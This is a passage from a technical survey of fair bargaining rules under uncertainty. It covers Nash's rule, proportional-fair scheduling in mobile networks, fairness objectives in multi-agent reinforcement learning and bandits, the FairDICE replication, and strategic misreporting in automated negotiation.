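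The group can avoid the loss by judging every later choice from one fixed starting point, as Garrabrant's couple does. Gustafsson objects that this point is arbitrary, because we could always describe the situation as beginning earlier. If we instead start from the first choice an agent ever faces, the loss returns when Alice makes the choice after heads, Bob makes the choice after tails, and neither has faced a choice before, because each then starts from a point after the coin has landed. Starting from the beginning of time avoids this, but it is unclear what expected well-being people who might never have existed had then.

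He also objects that a group sticking to its plan will sometimes knowingly favour the better-off person. After heads, the group gives Alice 1.9 and Bob 0.5 although both could have had 1, and there is no longer any uncertainty to justify this.

Both objections are more serious for a general theory of morality than for a bargain. Agents who sign a contract have an obvious starting point, the moment of signing, and they needn't believe that the worse-off person always has priority. The arbitrariness of the starting point does matter for a scheduler nobody signed a contract with, and for Garrabrant's suggestion that people should keep agreements they never made.

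### Settling before or after the news

If agents can choose when to bargain, they may disagree about that too. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, identifies the rules that avoid this conflict. Agents who don't yet know which agreements will be feasible can settle on a plan now, or wait until they know and then apply the rule. Linearity requires both courses to give every agent the same expected utility. Concavity, the counterpart of the earlier requirement for uncertain fallbacks, requires only that no agent expect to do worse by settling now than by waiting.

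Myerson proves that any efficient rule that satisfies linearity must be utilitarian with fixed weights. He also proves that any efficient rule that satisfies concavity and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian, where an egalitarian rule equalises gains in some fixed units. Nash's rule is neither, so it must sometimes give an agent a reason to wait. The table shows Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, in that order, under four rules.

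| Rule | Settle before the news | Wait for the news |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.68 and 2.44 | 0.60 and 2.60 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.68 and 2.44 | 0.60 and 2.60 |
| Unscaled sum | 0.60 and 2.60 | 0.60 and 2.60 |
| Equal gains, using lotteries | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.87 and 0.87 |

Under Nash's rule, Bob prefers to bargain after the news and Alice before it. Under the equal-gains rule, both prefer to bargain before the news, and under the unscaled sum, neither cares about the timing.

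The relative utilitarian rule has the same problem as Nash's, because its scales can change with the news. Before the news, Bob's best expected utility is 2.6, so his 0.8 loss from choosing Atlanta over Boston counts as only about 0.31, and Alice's 0.4 gain outweighs it. When the offer fails, his best outcome falls to 1 and the same loss counts as 0.8. A couple that recalculates the scales would then switch back to Boston, and the broker could exploit them as easily as a couple using Nash's rule.

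Peitler describes how Baris adapted Myerson's approach to derive the relative utilitarian rule by requiring that plans made under uncertainty be consistent. As the table shows, that requirement can't cover cases where new information changes an agent's best outcome.

### Two AIs that would merge only on a coin toss

The decision theorist Wei Dai described a case in which agents would have to give up the independence axiom to cooperate at all. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its preferred item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a destructive war or by taking half the universe each.

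Dai had earlier suggested that two AIs could cooperate by handing their resources to a new AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, but this doesn't work here. Suppose the new AI gives both goals equal weight and thinks it could succeed with staples slightly more often than with paperclips. It will devote everything to staples, so the paperclip AI will refuse to merge if it knows this in advance. Both would accept a merger that gave each goal a chance of about one half, but an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer such a lottery to pursuing the more promising goal. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational by the usual standard.

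The AIs can avoid building an irrational successor by tossing the coin first. They hand over their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. This successor satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory. The agreement to create it still violates them, because the AIs prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes, but this happens only once. The loser can't reopen the bargain because it has already given up its resources.

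The coin doesn't have to be fair. Each AI will compare the merger with its chances in a war. Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.3, the staple AI would win with probability 0.5, and both would fail with probability 0.2. If the merged AI is certain to achieve whichever goal it pursues, Nash's rule divides that 0.2 equally, giving paperclips a chance of 0.4 and staples 0.6.

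### What people choose before and after a draw

In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment on how people choose at each stage of a lottery. They explain it with a task in which two equally deserving households, A and B, will share twenty tickets, and one randomly chosen ticket will win a cash prize. Household A already has the ten red tickets, which it did nothing to earn. The participant decides who gets the ten blue ones.

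Most people give all ten blue tickets to B, so that each household has a 50 per cent chance. But if they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, and can reassign the blue tickets, most split them equally between A and B. Household A then wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue, so its overall chance is 75 per cent. This switch was the most common pattern in the experiment, and it didn't become rarer with experience. Most participants strictly preferred their choices, so tie-breaking doesn't explain them.

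Someone who applied Nash's rule afresh at each stage would make these choices. But by the standard of the original plan they are a mistake, because they reduce the product of the households' chances from 0.25 to 0.1875.

Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. Participants might care about each household's overall chance but fail to stick to their plans, in which case those who foresee this should want to prevent it. Or they might follow a simple rule, such as dividing whatever is still undecided equally, and see nothing wrong with the result, in which case they should want to stay free to change their plans. When given the choice, roughly 40 per cent of participants strictly preferred to commit themselves and roughly 30 per cent strictly preferred to stay flexible.

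These figures seem to favour the first explanation, but the participants most likely to switch disproportionately wanted flexibility. Commitment was most popular among people who were unlikely to switch anyway, and Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of them just wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. When participants were asked to specify in advance what should happen after each possible draw, many still chose to divide the tickets evenly at the start and then to divide evenly those that could still win. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to follow a simple rule of equal treatment, though participants differed.

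The participants in this experiment were dividing a prize between others. In an earlier experiment by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, players had a stake in the outcome and revised their choices only occasionally, but selfishness and expectations about the other player may have affected the results. The two experiments suggest that people overseeing a shared system may approve a lottery in advance and then want to soften its result, without seeing this as inconsistent, though neither experiment shows that reopening an agreement is right.

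## The two objectives in scheduling and multi-agent learning

Mobile networks share out a resource under uncertainty hundreds of times a second, and their usual method is close to the ex ante Nash rule. A base station sends data to many phones over the same channel and decides in each short time slot which phone to serve. How much data a phone can receive in a slot depends on its signal strength, which varies as people move. Designers of programs that learn to act on behalf of several agents face the same choice between judging average results and judging single results, and their choice also affects which algorithms work.

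### Proportional fairness in mobile networks

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that two families of methods for controlling data rates settle at an allocation that is proportionally fair. A set of rates x₁, …, x_N has this property if, for every other feasible set y₁, …, y_N,

(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + (y_N − x_N)/x_N ≤ 0.

If the network switched from the proportionally fair allocation to any other, the percentage losses would add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling in Cellular Networks* (2019) notes that this allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates. A small change in a rate changes its logarithm by the proportional change in the rate, so at the maximum no feasible change can make the proportional changes add up to more than zero. Maximising the sum of the logarithms also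 maximises the product of the rates, so proportional fairness is Nash's rule with the disagreement point set at a rate of zero.

In a mobile network, the rates in the product are long-run averages. *Multiuser Switched Diversity Scheduling Schemes* (2012) states the objective as the product of the users' expected rates.

Suppose two users share a channel, and each user's possible rate in each slot is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. The scheduler could split every slot equally, or give the whole slot to the user with the higher rate and split only ties.

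| Possible rates | Data received if the scheduler splits every slot | Data received if it serves the better rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Average | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

Serving the better rate gives each user 25 per cent more data on average than splitting every slot, and no other plan has a higher product of averages. But in half of all slots, one user gets nothing. If we multiply the users' data within each slot and then average, splitting every slot scores 1 and serving the better rate scores 0.625. The ex post Nash rule, applied to each slot separately, would therefore split every slot.

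The imbalance matters less over longer periods. After 100 slots, each user has received about 125 units, and the gap between them is typically about 21. After 10,000 slots, each has received about 12,500 units, and the typical gap is about 212. Applying the ex post rule to the average over two slots instead of one is enough to reverse its ranking of these two plans, because the covariance penalty for opposite outcomes halves. Serving the user with the better rate then scores 1.09, and splitting every slot still scores 1.

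These figures assume that the rates change independently from slot to slot. A phone carried behind a building may have a poor signal for many slots in a row, and its user may have to wait that long.

Schedulers control this delay by choosing the period over which they average rates. In each slot, a proportional-fair scheduler serves the user with the largest ratio I/A, where I is the rate the user could get now and A is the average rate it has recently received. If the scheduler averages over a window of W slots, serving a user adds about I/W to that user's average, a proportional gain of I/(WA). Choosing the largest ratio therefore raises the sum of the logarithms as much as possible in that slot. *A Lookback Scheduling Framework for Long-Term Quality-of-Service Over Multiple Cells* (2014) explains that a short window makes the scheduler serve everyone often, while a long one lets it wait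 for each user's signal to peak, which increases both total throughput and delays.

*Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks-Part II* examines the extreme case of a one-slot window, in which the scheduler can't take advantage of changes over time. In its simulations, the different scheduling methods still achieve much the same throughput and fairness if the channel consists of many frequencies whose quality varies widely, because the scheduler can give each user good frequencies within the same slot.

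The rule also protects users far from the base station, because it compares each user's rate with that user's own average. Suppose user 2's possible rates were 10 and 30 instead of 1 and 3. A scheduler that maximised total data would always serve user 2, giving the users averages of 0 and 20. Because proportional fairness is scale invariant, it would divide the slots as before, giving averages of 1.25 and 12.5. TU Berlin's *Scheduling Algorithms* states that every 3G, 4G and 5G system uses a proportional-fair scheduler.

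Engineers sometimes want more uncertainty. In a large network, some user's signal is probably near its peak at any moment, so the network gains by serving that user (Tse and Viswanath, *Fundamentals of Wireless Communication*, chapter 6). The gain depends on how much the signals vary. If both users in the example always had a rate of 2, each would average 1.0, but if their rates were 0 or 4 with equal chance, each would average 1.5. *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas* (Viswanath, Tse and Laroia, 2002) therefore proposes making signals fluctuate more with several transmit antennas where they would otherwise be too steady.

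All this assumes that users care about their average rate, but a voice call needs a steady rate. *Hard Fairness Versus Proportional Fairness in Wireless Communications* (2008) compares proportional fairness with "hard fairness", under which every user gets its desired rate in every slot, whatever the state of its channel. In the two-user example, a scheduler that had to give both users the same rate in every slot could guarantee only 0.5, because that is all they can get when both signals are poor. Average rate over thousands of slots is the wrong utility function for a voice call, and changing the bargaining rule will not correct that.

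### Many runs or one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards those actions bring. Let Gᵢ be the total reward agent i gets from one run of the policy, and let f be a welfare function, such as the product, that turns the agents' totals into a single score. Researchers distinguish two objectives:

- the scalarised expected return (SER), f(E[G₁], …, E[G_N])
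- the expected scalarised return (ESR), E[f(G₁, …, G_N)].

If f is the product of the agents' returns and disagreement is worth zero to every agent, maximising SER is the ex ante Nash rule and maximising ESR is the ex post Nash rule.

*MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems for multi-agent learning, explains that SER suits users who care about the results of many runs and ESR suits those who care about each run. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice.

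This advice needs a qualification when the totals belong to different agents, because repetition evens out their results only if the same agents take part each time. If two agents toss a fair coin for the slot every day for a year, each has about a 95 per cent chance of winning between 164 and 201 times. If a different pair tosses the coin each day, half of the agents never get a slot, although the policy has run just as often. SER gives the policy the same score in both cases.

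Much of this research concerns a single user with several goals, such as a robot's owner who wants the robot to be fast and to save energy. The formulas are the same, but nobody has a complaint if one goal does badly in a particular run, so the case for ESR has to rest on the user's preferences.

Choosing f also means deciding how much to favour the worst-off. Kim, Moondra and colleagues consider a family of functions that runs from the average of the agents' totals, through their geometric mean, to the minimum. Because small changes within this family can lead to very different policies, the researchers compute a small set of policies such that, for every function in the family, at least one policy achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. In one example, where a health organisation with limited staff has to decide which people to contact, three policies are enough to guarantee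 60 per cent of the best score for every function. The method works for both SER and ESR, but the designer has to pick one of them first.

### Why ordinary learning methods fail

Most reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation. This works when the goal is to maximise a sum, because rewards already received add the same amount to every option and so can't affect which is best. It fails when the goal is to maximise the product of the agents' totals, because an extra unit for agent 1 is worth more if agent 2 already has a lot.

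For example, suppose chance gives one unit to either agent with equal probability, and then the program has one more unit to give.

| Who gets the second unit | Product of expected totals (SER) | Expected product of totals (ESR) |
|---|---|---|
| Always agent 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Either agent, by a fair coin | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whichever agent missed out before | 1 | 1 |

To maximise ESR, the program has to keep track of who got the first unit. The standard remedy is to add each agent's total reward so far to the description of the situation. The program can then treat f(G₁, …, G_N) as a single reward that arrives at the end, and dynamic programming works again. But if each agent could have any of 100 totals, this would multiply the number of situations by 10,000 for two agents and by 10 billion for five.

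A program that maximises SER doesn't need this memory, because the expected totals depend only on how often it takes each action in each situation. It may need to randomise instead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, give an example with two actions, one worth 1 to agent A and 4 to agent B, and the other worth 3 and 1. If the program chooses the first action with probability p, the product of expected rewards is

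(3 − 2p)(1 + 3p),

which is highest at p = 7/12. The expected rewards are then 1.83 and 2.75, and their product is 5.04. Always choosing the first action would give a product of 4, and always choosing the second would give 3. A program that maximises ESR would always choose the first action, because its product is larger.

Ordinary methods can maximise a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, but they can miss the best mixture of actions even when the fixed weights are right. As in Borch's condition, the right weights are inversely proportional to the agents' expected rewards, so here they are 1/1.83 and 1/2.75. With these weights, both actions score exactly 2, so the program may choose either one instead of the mixture that the weights were derived from.

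SER has another problem with dynamic programming. A program that recalculates the objective from its current position may abandon a plan that was best at the start, as in Alice and Bob's choice of fallback.

Kim, Lee and colleagues describe ESR as a lower bound on the objective they want to maximise, which is a form of SER. This is true if f is the sum of logarithms or the geometric mean, because averaging outcomes before applying either function never lowers the score. It can fail if f is the product, because the expected product is larger than the product of the averages when two agents tend to do well or badly together. Even where the bound holds, ESR is an approximation to the right objective only if the designer has already decided that average outcomes are what matter.

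Memory can also affect how agents behave. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) studies games in which the agent that moves first has an advantage. In one game, the leader gets 2 and the other agent gets 1, so if the same agent leads for ten rounds, the totals are 20 and 10, while taking turns gives each agent 15. Fixed turns can fail in games with a known end, because the leader in the last round has no reason to act fairly, which weakens the reason to act fairly in earlier rounds. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi instead let a mediator with a record of each agent's past rewards choose the leader, so that it can reward fair behaviour with another chance to lead.

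### Learning what the agents want

So far the scheduler or program has known what each option is worth to each agent. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, it has to find out. The learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward only from the arm it chose. In the multi-agent version, every arm gives a separate reward to each of N agents, so the learner has to estimate μⱼₖ, the average reward that agent j gets from arm k. If the learner chooses arm k with probability pₖ, its score for the round is the Nash social welfare

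NSW(p) = ∏ⱼ (Σₖ pₖμⱼₖ).

This is the ex ante Nash rule applied to each round, with disagreement worth zero. The learner's regret after T rounds is how far its total score falls short of what it would have been had the learner used the best probabilities from the start. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

Hossain, Micha and Shah introduced this problem in 2021, according to *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024). Their best algorithm has regret of at most √T times the smaller of NK and √N·K^1.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) lowers this bound to √(NKT) + NK. With ten agents and ten arms, the bounds are 100√T and 10√T + 100.

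If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds can't exceed T, so a bound of 100√T is uninformative until T passes 10,000. In the 2022 paper's experiments, the older algorithm's regret still looked almost linear after 500,000 rounds. The older algorithm sometimes did better in the first 10,000 rounds with few agents and arms, but the newer one was ahead by about round 25,000.

A small regret can be misleading when there are many agents. If ten agents could each expect 0.5 per round, the best product is only about 0.001. A learner that gave them all nothing for 1,000 rounds would have a total regret below 1.

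*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* avoids this by using the geometric mean, which stays at 0.5 in that case. The best probabilities are the same, but learning them with low regret is harder because the geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. If one of two agents gets 1, raising the other's expected reward from 0 to 0.01 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1, so small errors in estimating the reward of an agent who gets very little can add a lot of regret. The regret grows as T^((N−1)/N), which is T^0.9 for ten agents, and no algorithm can improve on this exponent. The best dependence on the numbers of agents and arms is still unknown. If an adversary can choose the rewards and the learner sees only the results of its own choices, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret falls to zero.

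These measures of regret also penalise taking turns. Suppose arm 1 gives 1 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, and arm 2 does the reverse. A learner that alternates between the arms gives both agents the same total after every two rounds. But each round leaves one agent with nothing, so every round scores 0, whereas choosing the arm by a fair coin flip scores 0.25. Applying the welfare function to the agents' cumulative rewards would remove this penalty, and the 2024 paper notes that some related work does so. The cumulative measure seems more sensible for agents that use the same system every day.

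*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that learn without a central coordinator. Each agent chooses its own arms, observes several kinds of reward and exchanges estimates with its neighbours over a network whose links change over time. The agents value the kinds of reward differently, so each one also estimates what an arm would be worth to the others. Wang and Xu prove that regret measured by Nash welfare grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds. For a second algorithm, which only has to find arms that are Pareto efficient on average, regret grows no faster than √T. Over 10,000 rounds, these rates are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants.

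Wang and Xu interpret the difference as the extra regret that fairness requires. But both figures are upper bounds, and a better algorithm or tighter proof might reduce the first. The two kinds of regret also measure different things, since an arm that gives everything to one agent can be Pareto efficient.

The similar term "Nash regret" refers to fairness between rounds. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), the learner tries to maximise the geometric mean of its expected rewards across rounds. This makes sense if each round affects a different person, such as a new patient in a trial. Expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 in two rounds have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so the measure discourages a learner from sacrificing early patients to help later ones.

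### FairDICE and its replication

When experimenting on users is too risky, a program has to learn from records of past decisions, which is called offline reinforcement learning. FairDICE, a method from Kim, Lee and colleagues, looks for a policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. The parameter β sets the size of the penalty.

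The method learns a weight for each objective along with the policy. The penalty also solves the earlier problem of ties. Suppose the first action makes up 70 per cent of the records in the two-action example. With β set to 1, the best policy chooses it 66 per cent of the time, and a program that maximises the weighted sum with the same penalty finds the same policy.

Kim, Lee and colleagues first tested FairDICE in a small simulated building where an agent can walk to any of three goals, each counted as a separate objective. The data came from 300 random walks. Jain's index measures how equal the returns are across the goals, from 1/3 if only one goal has any return to 1 if all three have the same return.

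| Policy | Total expected return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Maximise the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE with Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

FairDICE made the goals' average rewards across runs almost equal and lost only about 5 per cent of the total. But each run rewards one goal and leaves the other two with nothing, just as a coin toss for the slot leaves one agent with nothing. If the goals belonged to three people and the program ran once, the expected product of their rewards would be zero under every policy.

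The second set of tests used simulated robots that had to balance goals such as speed and energy use. Kim, Lee and colleagues reported that FairDICE matched or beat the best results that three other methods achieved across many different weights. Its performance also seemed to depend very little on β.

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that a programming error had invalidated the robot results. When FairDICE imitates recorded actions, it is supposed to give more weight to those that contribute more to fair returns. In the robot experiments, the code combined two lists of numbers incorrectly and gave every action the same weight, so the program just copied the recorded behaviour and β had no effect. The original team confirmed the error.

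After Adema and colleagues corrected the code, FairDICE's results depended heavily on β. Most values made it worse than plain copying, and no clear pattern showed which value to use. With the best β for each dataset, FairDICE did about as well as copying on most datasets and clearly better on one robot with expert data. Adema and colleagues suggest that copying did well because the policies that produced the data behaved similarly and were already reasonable compromises.

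The error didn't affect the experiments with the three goals. Adema and colleagues could not reproduce those results from the published description, but they matched them exactly after the original team sent its code. The method's theory also held up. The method's main practical weakness is that someone has to choose β. The obvious way is to try several policies on real users, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

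Adema and colleagues also tested FairDICE on unfair records. When 80 per cent of the recorded visits were to one goal, Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In another test, a program divided rewards among 100 people in overlapping groups, and groups that had received more were likely to get better offers later. FairDICE came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but failed when it learned from decisions that had always favoured one group.

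## When the agents do the bargaining themselves

The rules so far assume the agents' utilities are known or estimate them from observed rewards. A scheduler can measure data rates, but it can't inspect another company's software to find out how much its owner wants a slot. *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) describes agents that arrange meetings with other people's agents or ask a company's agents for information. Such agents have to negotiate, and each may gain by misstating its preferences.

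### A coin toss for the harder job

Negotiating agents can use lotteries to share work as well as resources. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives an example in which two agents can achieve both their goals with either of two plans. One plan has a job that takes 6 units of work and a job that takes 3, while the other has two jobs that take 5 each. The first plan takes less work in total, but neither agent wants the larger job. The agents can toss a coin to decide who does it, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a mixed deal. With a fair coin, each agent expects to do 4.5 units of work, compared with 5 under the second plan.

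An agent's utility from a deal is its cost of reaching its goal alone minus its expected cost under the deal. Working alone is therefore the disagreement point, and the ex ante Nash rule maximises the product of these utilities. Suppose each agent's cost alone is 6. The coin toss then gives each an expected gain of 1.5, compared with 1 under the equal plan. But the loser of the toss gains nothing, so the ex post Nash rule selects the equal plan, just as it selected the time-share over the coin toss for the slot.

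If agent 2 could reach its goal alone for only 5, the coin would no longer be fair. When agent 1 takes the harder job with probability p, the agents' expected gains are 3 − 3p and 3p − 1. Their product is highest at p = 2/3, where each agent's expected gain is 1. Adjusting the odds takes the place of payments, because an agent with a worse alternative accepts a higher chance of the harder job.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments. Without that assumption, agent 2 would abandon the deal whenever it lost this toss, since the harder job is more work than it would do alone. They also assume that designers build agents to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $100 to a certain $50, so no agent in their model is risk-averse.

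Agents whose goals conflict can still use a mixed deal for part of the work. If two robots want different blocks in the same place and both need the same stack taken apart first, they can take it apart together and then toss a coin to decide whose block goes there.

### Lies about the alternative

Agents have a reason to exaggerate how well they could do alone, because a better alternative gets an agent an easier share of the work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied this in a problem about postmen who can exchange letters before setting out. Suppose two postmen each have one letter for a northern village and one for a southern village. The villages are on separate roads, and the round trip takes 2 units of work to the north and 4 to the south. Either postman would do 6 units working alone, but if they exchange letters, they need to do only 6 between them. If both tell the truth, they can toss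 a fair coin to decide who goes north. Each then expects to do 3 units of work, a gain of 3 over working alone.

Now agent 1 hides its northern letter. It appears to need only the trip south, at a cost of 4, so the apparent saving from cooperation falls from 6 to 4. Nash's rule gives each agent half of that saving, which leaves agent 1 with an expected cost of 2 and agent 2 with an expected cost of 4. The agents can get this split by sending agent 1 north and agent 2 south. Agent 1 delivers the hidden letter on the way and saves 4, while agent 2 saves only 2.

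A riskier lottery removes the profit from this lie. In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent delivers everything and the coin decides which. To give agent 1 an apparent expected cost of 2, the coin must send it on both trips with probability 1/3. The rest of the time agent 1 still has to go north by itself with the hidden letter. Its true expected cost is

⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 2 = 3.33,

so it gains 2.67, less than the 3 it would get by telling the truth. However, honesty has a price here. The all-or-nothing deal leaves one agent with a cost of 6 and the other with none, whereas the honest toss for north and south leaves them with 2 and 4.

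Lotteries don't remove every incentive to lie. *The case of the lying postman* shows that an agent can gain by hiding letters when agents negotiate over mixed deals. It also proves that decoys, which are letters a lying agent manufactures, never benefit that agent when the roads form a tree, with no loops. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) found in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* that lying can also benefit an agent in some negotiations about moving blocks.

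Sometimes an agent knows what another agent wants but not how badly. Two drivers at a junction can each see which lane the other is in, but not how much the other would pay to go first. For such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two mechanisms, one strict and one tolerant, in which agents declare what their goals are worth. The strict mechanism is more stable, meaning agents have less reason to depart from the recommended strategy, but the tolerant one is more efficient.

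### False reports with yes-or-no preferences

Aziz and Brown prove that Nash's rule rewards some false reports even when agents can say only which items they want, not how much they want them. In their example of envy under Nash's rule, with five agents and five items, agent 2 says it wants items 1 and 2, and gets item 1 with probability 11/20. Suppose agent 2 really wants only item 1. If it says so, it gets that item with probability 1/2, so it does better by claiming to want item 2 as well.

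The false claim doubles agent 2's apparent disagreement utility, because a random item would seem to satisfy it twice as often. Nash's rule therefore gives it a higher apparent utility, 0.65. Agents 3 and 4 want only item 2 and need most of it, which leaves only a tenth of it for agent 2. The other 0.55 has to come from item 1, which is the item agent 2 really wants.

Both the postman, who hid a wish, and this agent, who invented one, gained by making disagreement look less bad for themselves. If disagreement is worth zero to everyone, the plain product rule is strategyproof for yes-or-no utilities, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting what it wants, including by claiming extra items.

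That protection disappears when agents can report two levels of utility other than 1 and 0. In another of Aziz and Brown's examples, agents can receive any amount of each item, and agent 1 values one item at 10 and the other four at 1 each. If it claims that the other four are worth 8 each, it keeps all of its favourite item and also gets a total of three eighths of an item from the others. Its true utility rises from 10 to 10.375.

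### Pretending to be bold

An agent can also lie about its attitude to risk. Nash's rule gives a risk-averse agent fewer hours in the batch example, so agent 2 gains by appearing less cautious than it is. If it truthfully reports a utility of √w, it gets a guaranteed 22.67 hours, which gives it a utility of 4.76. If it claims w^0.9 instead, it gets a guaranteed 32.2 hours, and its true utility rises to 5.68.

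Claiming to be completely risk-neutral would be dangerous for agent 2. Nash's rule would then give it an average of 34 hours but would no longer determine which agent bears the risk. Agent 2 might get 34 hours from either batch, which it would like very much, or it might get nothing from the small batch and 68 hours from the large one. It values that gamble at only 4.12, less than what it gets by being honest. Its best lie is to claim just enough risk aversion that the rule still protects it from the risk.

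De Clippel's result about single goods implies that an agent gains nothing by pretending to be bold when the only question is who gets the slot. A designer can therefore remove the motive for this lie by having agents bargain over chances of winning a single prize. Agents could still gain by lying about their alternatives, such as whether another cluster has room.

### Alternating offers and the risk of breakdown

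Nash's rule can also describe what happens when nobody imposes a rule and the agents make offers to each other. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed this in 1986 with a model in which two agents take turns proposing an agreement. Whenever one refuses, there is a probability q that the talks end for good and both get their disagreement utilities. Otherwise the agent that refused makes the next proposal.

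Suppose the agents are bargaining over their chances of getting the slot, and let x be the chance that whoever is proposing asks for. The other agent will accept 1 − x if this is at least what it expects from refusing. If it refuses, the talks continue with probability 1 − q, and it can then ask for x itself. The proposer offers just enough to be accepted, so

1 − x = (1 − q)x, and therefore x = 1/(2 − q).

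The first proposer gets the slot with probability 52.6 per cent when the risk of breakdown is 10 per cent, and 50.25 per cent when the risk is 1 per cent. As the risk shrinks, the agreement approaches the fair coin toss that Nash's rule selects.

The same reasoning produces Nash's product in general. Let a₁ and a₂ be the agents' utilities from the agreement that agent 1 always proposes, and b₁ and b₂ their utilities from the one that agent 2 always proposes. Each agent offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal, so with disagreement worth zero, a₂ = (1 − q)b₂ and b₁ = (1 − q)a₁. Then

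a₁a₂ = a₁(1 − q)b₂ = b₁b₂.

The two proposals always have the same product. They lie on either side of the agreement with the largest product, and both approach it as q approaches zero. In the batch example with q = 0.1, agent 1 proposes a guaranteed 20.3 hours for agent 2, and agent 2 asks for 25.1. With q = 0.01, the figures are 22.4 and 22.9, close to the 22.67 that Nash's rule gives.

No planner takes part in this process, and neither agent has to care about fairness. But each agent must know the other's utilities and expect the other to reason in the same way. If an agent doesn't know how cautious its opponent is, it might refuse a reasonable offer, either to find out or to seem bold, and some of these refusals will make the talks break down.

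Rubinstein's original 1982 model had no risk of breakdown. Agents settled because they preferred an earlier deal to a later one. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that this version can also lead to Nash's formula, but the utilities then have to reflect the agents' preferences about delay. The disagreement point becomes what the agents get while they bargain, which may differ from what they would get by leaving. A designer who wants to predict an agreement therefore needs to know whether the agents settle mainly to avoid a breakdown or to avoid delay.

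John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's rule in 1972 to agents that don't know each other's utilities, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* includes their axioms. Their version treats each type an agent might be, such as a cautious or a bold agent 2, as a separate party. It raises each type's expected gain to the power of that type's probability and multiplies the results. Even an unlikely type gets some protection, because an agreement that gives it no gain makes the product zero.

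### A protocol that tests each claim

Peitler derived the relative utilitarian rule from axioms about rational group choice and designed a protocol that leads to it. An arbitrator can run the protocol without knowing the agents' utilities. Each agent proposes an agreement and rates how good it is for every agent, on a scale from 0 (disagreement) to 1 (that agent's best outcome).

If all the proposals are identical, the agents carry out the agreement. If two agents make different proposals, the proposal whose numbers have the higher total goes to a vote. If the totals are equal, both agents get their disagreement utilities. The agent that made the other proposal votes first. Each agent can accept the agreement or reject it and take a gamble. With a probability equal to its stated number, the agent that gambles can choose any outcome. Otherwise, the result is disagreement.

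An agent's best outcome is worth 1 and disagreement is worth 0, so the gamble is worth the number stated for that agent. If that number overstates the agreement's value to the agent, the agent does better by rejecting the agreement. The vote therefore tests whether the numbers are accurate, and the relative utilitarian rule selects the agreement whose accurate numbers have the highest total.

In the batch example, that agreement guarantees 18.06 hours to agent 2. On the scaled measure, it is worth 0.734 to agent 1 and 0.531 to agent 2, a total of 1.266. Suppose agent 2 instead proposes Nash's contract, which is worth 0.667 and 0.595, a total of 1.262. To get its proposal to a vote, agent 2 must overstate at least one of these two values. If it overstates agent 1's, agent 1 rejects the contract and takes the gamble. If it overstates its own, agent 1 can foresee that agent 2 would later reject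 the contract for a gamble that the overstatement has made more valuable to agent 2, probably leaving agent 1 with nothing. Agent 1 therefore rejects the contract first in this case too. Agent 2 does better by accepting the original agreement.

The same mechanism can correct a bad starting point. If both agents had stated their true values and were about to settle on Nash's contract, agent 1 could propose the relative utilitarian contract and state values of 0.733 and 0.531. These are slightly below the true values but still add up to more than 1.262, so the proposal would go to a vote and both agents would accept it.

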